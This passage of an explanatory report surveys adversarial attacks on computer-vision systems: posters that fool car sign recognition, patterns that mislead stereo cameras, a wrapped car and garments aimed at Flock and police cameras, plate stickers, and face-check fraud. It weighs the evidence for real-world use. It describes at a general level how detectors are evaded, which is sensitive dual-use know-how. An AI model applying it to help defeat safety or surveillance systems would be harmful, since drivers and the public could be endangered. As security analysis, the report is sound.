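*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) then tested appearing attacks on production systems. The team used an image generator to design posters that look like graffiti or advertising but are detected as a stop sign or a 5 km/h limit. The posters succeeded 97% of the time against the sign recognition systems of two leading car brands. When the team filmed the posters outdoors and ran a research detector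 on the video, the stop-sign version worked in only 47.8% of frames at night. Ma and colleagues expect that the attack would still succeed every time on a car with sign memory.

The contrast between 97% and 6.67% fits the theory, but memory is unlikely to be the only cause. The posters also transferred far better than older attacks, averaging 82.7% in a digital test on eight detectors, compared with 17.0% for SIB's appearing attack. The two studies share authors, including Wang, so no independent team has yet confirmed the difference on production cars.

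Showing the wrong sign on the dashboard does not necessarily lead to a crash. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a driver who looked at the road would have seen the stop sign that the car missed. When the car acts on its own, later stages of the system may correct the error. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made a detector miss more than 70% of objects had no effect on a full system with tracking, planning and control. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) therefore includes automatic emergency braking and the human driver in its tests of OpenPilot, which owners can install in ordinary cars.

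Attackers can also trigger safety features such as emergency braking. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used simple repeating patterns to mislead stereo cameras, which judge distance by comparing two views. The patterns made one commercial camera place obstacles up to 12 metres too close or 20 metres too far away. In a real-world driving test, half a second of these errors triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous-driving framework. The test did not use a production car's own driving system.

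None of these teams tested a robotaxi. UC Irvine's statement cites Waymo's more than 150,000 autonomous rides a week as a reason for concern, but the study used ordinary consumer cars with a driver at the wheel.

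## Reports of use outside the laboratory

People trying to avoid surveillance are the most visible users of adversarial patterns outside research. They publish their designs, sell them and film them in front of real cameras. Criminals have good reason to hide their methods, and in known cases they have mostly used much simpler ones.

### The wrapped Toyota at Def Con

Bill Swearingen, a security professional from Kansas City, runs noRecognition, a project that designs patterns for clothing and cars. He presented it in August 2026 at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. He and the car channel Donut Media had wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and driven it past a Flock camera. Police across the United States use Flock's roadside cameras, which capture billions of licence plates a month, according to OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance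 cameras* (2026).

Swearingen told the news site TechCrunch, "We proved it was effective," according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). Bitdefender reported that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) more cautiously called the demonstration a single test, since Donut Media had not yet released its video.

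The result looked weaker in the video. Carscoops (2026) reported in September that the camera identified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with over 90% confidence. Swearingen said that the camera saves a photograph only at 75% or above, so the pattern had to lower the confidence below that. The camera still detected the car when its whole body was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

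There is public evidence that one heavily covered car got past one Flock camera, but it is less clear that the pattern was responsible. In the robotic car trial, plain squares had much of the same effect as the adversarial patches at close range. Carscoops mentions no equivalent control run, which would use a Yaris with plain vinyl over its body and windows. It also doesn't say how many times the car drove past, which matters because plate readers make mistakes without any attack. Neither Carscoops article includes a response from Flock.

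The larger claims rest on Swearingen's own account. He told TechCrunch that he ran about 31 million tests over a year, first against single detectors and then with a reinforcement-learning model that proposes a pattern, tests it on detection software and adjusts it if the software still detects the object. He said the model had produced patterns that defeat all 11 open-source algorithms he tried, including software used in systems associated with Flock, Axon's police body cameras and the face-recognition company Clearview AI.

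In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), Swearingen says that he has beaten every model he has tested but is still looking for "one pattern that works across many models at once". He has not found a single pattern that defeats all 11 systems, so he has yet to solve the transfer problem after 31 million digital tests.

*DarkCogswell* (2026), a very favourable hamradio.my blog post that relays the project's research page, lists five person detectors, four face detectors and two face-recognition models. It reports that in simulated tests on people not used in the search, full-body garments hid the wearer from one of the person detectors in 148 of 240 cases (61.7%). It says the project extracted this detector from the firmware of commercial surveillance cameras.

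If so, the attack on it was white-box, and anyone else who can buy such a camera and read its memory could do the same. The post also says that the project subtracts the effect of a plain black garment of the same size. This is the right control, but the post does not give the black garment's score for this detector.

A rate of 61.7% is also less useful to the wearer than it sounds. Someone who walks past five cameras and wants all of them to fail would succeed

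0.617⁵ ≈ 9%

of the time if the cameras failed independently. Cameras that run the same software would tend to fail together, which helps the wearer, but each camera also sees the person in many frames and from changing angles, which does not. The arithmetic is the same as for hiding a stop sign from an approaching car.

### What the camera still records

A wrapped car or a patterned shirt that a detector misses still appears in ordinary video, as TechSpot points out, and a person who watches the footage will see it. The driver or wearer may escape the automatic alert, the log entry and the search that finds every appearance of a person or car in a month of recordings. That is most of what people worried about mass tracking want, but it is little help to someone the police are already looking for.

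The pattern can make the person using it easier to find. Flock's system also identifies vehicles by make, colour, damage and decals, and Carscoops remarks that the Yaris would be easy to pick out among a million other cars. noRecognition generates each garment's pattern for a single buyer, so a human investigator who has seen the shirt once can look for it again.

Infrared imaging is another difficulty for printed patterns, because ink that forms a strong pattern in visible light may be nearly uniform in infrared. A designer who tested only ordinary pictures would not notice the problem. Carscoops reports that Flock's cameras seem to use a car's heat signature as well as its shape, and *Flock Cameras Can Still Record License Plates Using Infrared* (Chemello, 2026) reports that even a bin bag over the camera does not stop it from recording plates.

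### Plates and shirts

The musician and journalist Benn Jordan attacked the plate reader instead of the car detector. According to Hackaday's *A Deep Dive On Creepy Cameras* (2025), he made a transparent sticker that leaves a licence plate readable to people but not to software. Depending on the pattern, the software either misread the characters or failed to find a plate. Jordan had also built his own plate reader for $250 with YOLO, the detector family that many patch studies attack, and he put his code online.

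A sticker is far cheaper and less conspicuous than a wrap, but it leaves the car's make, colour and dents visible. Misreading a plate also creates a problem that failing to detect it does not, because the wrong characters may belong to somebody else's car.

Simon Weckert, a Berlin artist, made a shirt that hides its wearer from a person detector. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, published on 1 September, Koebler (2026) describes watching the box labelled "PERSON" vanish whenever he held the shirt in front of himself and return when he took it away. This was a physical test, but it used Weckert's own camera, running a version of YOLO that Weckert had used to design the pattern.

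Weckert's intended target is the Berlin police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy underground station. The police have not said which software they run, and Weckert says he cannot promise the shirt works there. He is in the same position as any transfer attacker who cannot query the target. He plans to release a new pattern for every new version of YOLO.

Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators can't train their systems on them. This can only delay that training, because operators can collect images whenever someone wears the patterns in front of their cameras.

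These patterns don't necessarily stop face recognition. Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* presents person detection and face recognition as different problems, and a shirt that stops a detector from drawing a box around the body still leaves the face uncovered. Claims that clothing defeats face recognition have a poor record. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reports that the Italian label Cap_able made this claim about its knitwear, and that the vendor NtechLab replied that its own system worked anyway. The article also notes that hardly anyone wears such clothes.

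In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tested designed disguises against live face recognition and compared the results with earlier computing research. They conclude that digital perturbations work well but do not capture the complexity of a live system. Trials of printed attacks on road signs showed the same gap.

More people may wear these clothes if they stop looking strange. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, built a garment that looks like a plain black T-shirt until a heating unit inside it activates dyes that reveal the pattern. Swearingen asked for $5,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August, though this measures interest rather than use. Vandalising the cameras is a simpler option for people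 who are angry about them, and OPB reports that some are doing so.

### Fraud with wigs and borrowed faces

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its case studies include both real crimes and exercises by security researchers, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how often criminals attack AI.

One of the crimes was a tax fraud in China. Starting in 2018, two people bought photographs of faces, animated them into short videos, and used modified phones to feed the videos to a face-recognition check in place of the camera's picture. They collected about $77 million through false invoices. They did not need to find the model's decision boundary, because the videos showed the faces the model was meant to accept.

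ATLAS also describes an exercise in which MITRE's own team fooled a commercial face-identification service with a printed pattern. The team computed the pattern using a substitute model and simulated views, as other patch designers do.

The 2025 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, by Vassilev and colleagues, also distinguishes the many evasion attacks that researchers have demonstrated only in research settings from a few real ones. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face check with masks, or with pictures and videos of someone else. Many were by people claiming unemployment benefits in other people's names. In a later case, prosecutors said that a man had used wigs to get false driving licences past the same company as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

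Whether these cases count as adversarial attacks depends on the definition. A photograph of a man in a wig fits the usual definition of an adversarial example, but it was made without any calculation or use of the research on gradients and queries. People who disagree about whether adversarial examples are common in crime or almost unknown may therefore be describing the same cases.

Crude methods also suit fraud because a fraudster needs only one acceptance and can try again under another name. A trick that works once in a hundred attempts may therefore be profitable, though it is useless to a person hiding from cameras, who has to evade all of them.

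### "Real attackers don't compute gradients"

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known statement of the sceptical case. The group, from universities and industry, argues that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, so researchers should describe threats in terms of cost.

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" takes its main evidence about images from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a bank or a shop to steal passwords. The detector examines how a page looks and passes uncertain cases to human analysts. The researchers identified 100 pages altered to evade the detector among about 4,600 it had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the page, such as the company's logo. The researchers found no sign of an optimised perturbation.

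This evidence is valuable because it comes from real attacks on a working product. However, the sample is biased because it contains pages the detector could not classify with confidence, so it would have missed any attack that got a page confidently classified as harmless. One company's queue also can't represent every target. But the phishing pages and the identity frauds support the same conclusion, even though they involve different crimes and different kinds of system.

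Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The organisations worried more about attackers corrupting their training data than about altered inputs. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) and found that research often assumes the attacker has more access than real systems allow.

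Both surveys predate the wide use of multimodal models. They also measure what defenders know and fear, not what attackers do, and a company without tools to detect an adversarial example cannot report one.

### Does the research describe the wrong attacker?

Eykholt and colleagues went further in October 2024, arguing that the field has held back defences by assuming too much of attackers, such as clean answers to unlimited queries and the ability to bypass any protection outside the model. A defence that stops most realistic attacks looks like a failure if it is judged against an attacker with full knowledge and endless patience. In their view, account limits, logs and human review should count as part of a model's security.

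The criticism is strong where the target gives no feedback, or where a flagged query gets the attacker's account closed. It is weaker for products that anyone can buy or query cheaply, since an attacker who owns the device can make unlimited attempts without its maker noticing. Tencent's researchers had broken into a Tesla's computer, and noRecognition reportedly extracted a detector from a camera.

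The argument that these attacks take too much effort to be practical also weakens as they become easier to run. Newer label-only attacks need far fewer queries than the Boundary Attack did, and a transfer attack such as O-Attack runs on a consumer graphics card. Jordan, a musician, and Weckert, an artist, both used free detection software to make patterns that worked on a camera. Weckert says he used gradient ascent, so at least one person outside the research community computes gradients.

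Cheaper tools do not give criminals a reason to switch to more sophisticated attacks while blurring a logo still works. They would have a reason if defenders learned to stop the simple tricks. Sophisticated attacks may therefore be rare as much because most systems are weak as because the attacks are difficult, and a company that has just fixed its simple vulnerabilities should not assume that it will keep facing the same kinds of attacks.

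### Tyres on bombers

Armies have a stronger motive than makers of adversarial shirts to hide things from detectors, and more money. The best public military example is still crude. From 2023, satellite pictures showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited the tyres as something that makes it hard for computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft, The War Zone reported. Observers had earlier suggested that the tyres were there to protect against drones, and Moore gave no figures for how well they work.

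It is plausible that the tyres would work. In Woo and Lee's tests on edited aerial images, a random pattern on a car's roof had most of the effect of an optimised patch. A commander who doesn't know which model the enemy uses, and can't query it, loses less effectiveness by using tyres than the research on optimised patterns might suggest.

A lack of public reports is weaker evidence of non-use for armies than for anyone else, because an army would keep it secret if it had found a reliable pattern or if one had fooled its drones. Thermal cameras are a further obstacle to military use, since a printed pattern does not by itself hide the heat of an engine or a body.

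### How much silence proves

Suppose that a share q of successful attacks becomes public, and that attacks come to light independently of one another. If N attacks have happened, the chance that nobody has heard of any of them is

(1 − q)ᴺ.

The table shows how many attacks could have happened before complete silence became unlikely, meaning that its chance fell to 5%.

| Share of attacks that becomes public | Attacks compatible with silence |
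|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | about 4 |
| 1 in 10 | about 28 |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |

How strongly a lack of reports suggests a lack of attacks depends on how likely an attack is to be discovered and reported. Nobody has measured this probability, and it must vary a great deal between targets. It is probably high for attacks that cause crashes. If altered road signs were regularly sending cars through junctions, investigators would have the wreck, the car's recordings and the sign, which would still be in place. The lack of such cases is fair evidence that these attacks are rare, but not that they would fail.

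For hiding attacks on surveillance cameras, q may be close to zero. If a Flock camera saves a picture only when it detects a vehicle with high confidence, a successful attack leaves no picture to find. An altered image that passes a content filter also goes unnoticed unless a user reports it. Even then, the moderator who removes the image has little reason to check whether someone altered its pixels or the filter made an ordinary mistake. To tell the two apart, the company would have to keep the image and test it, for example by checking whether a slight blur makes the filter classify it correctly.
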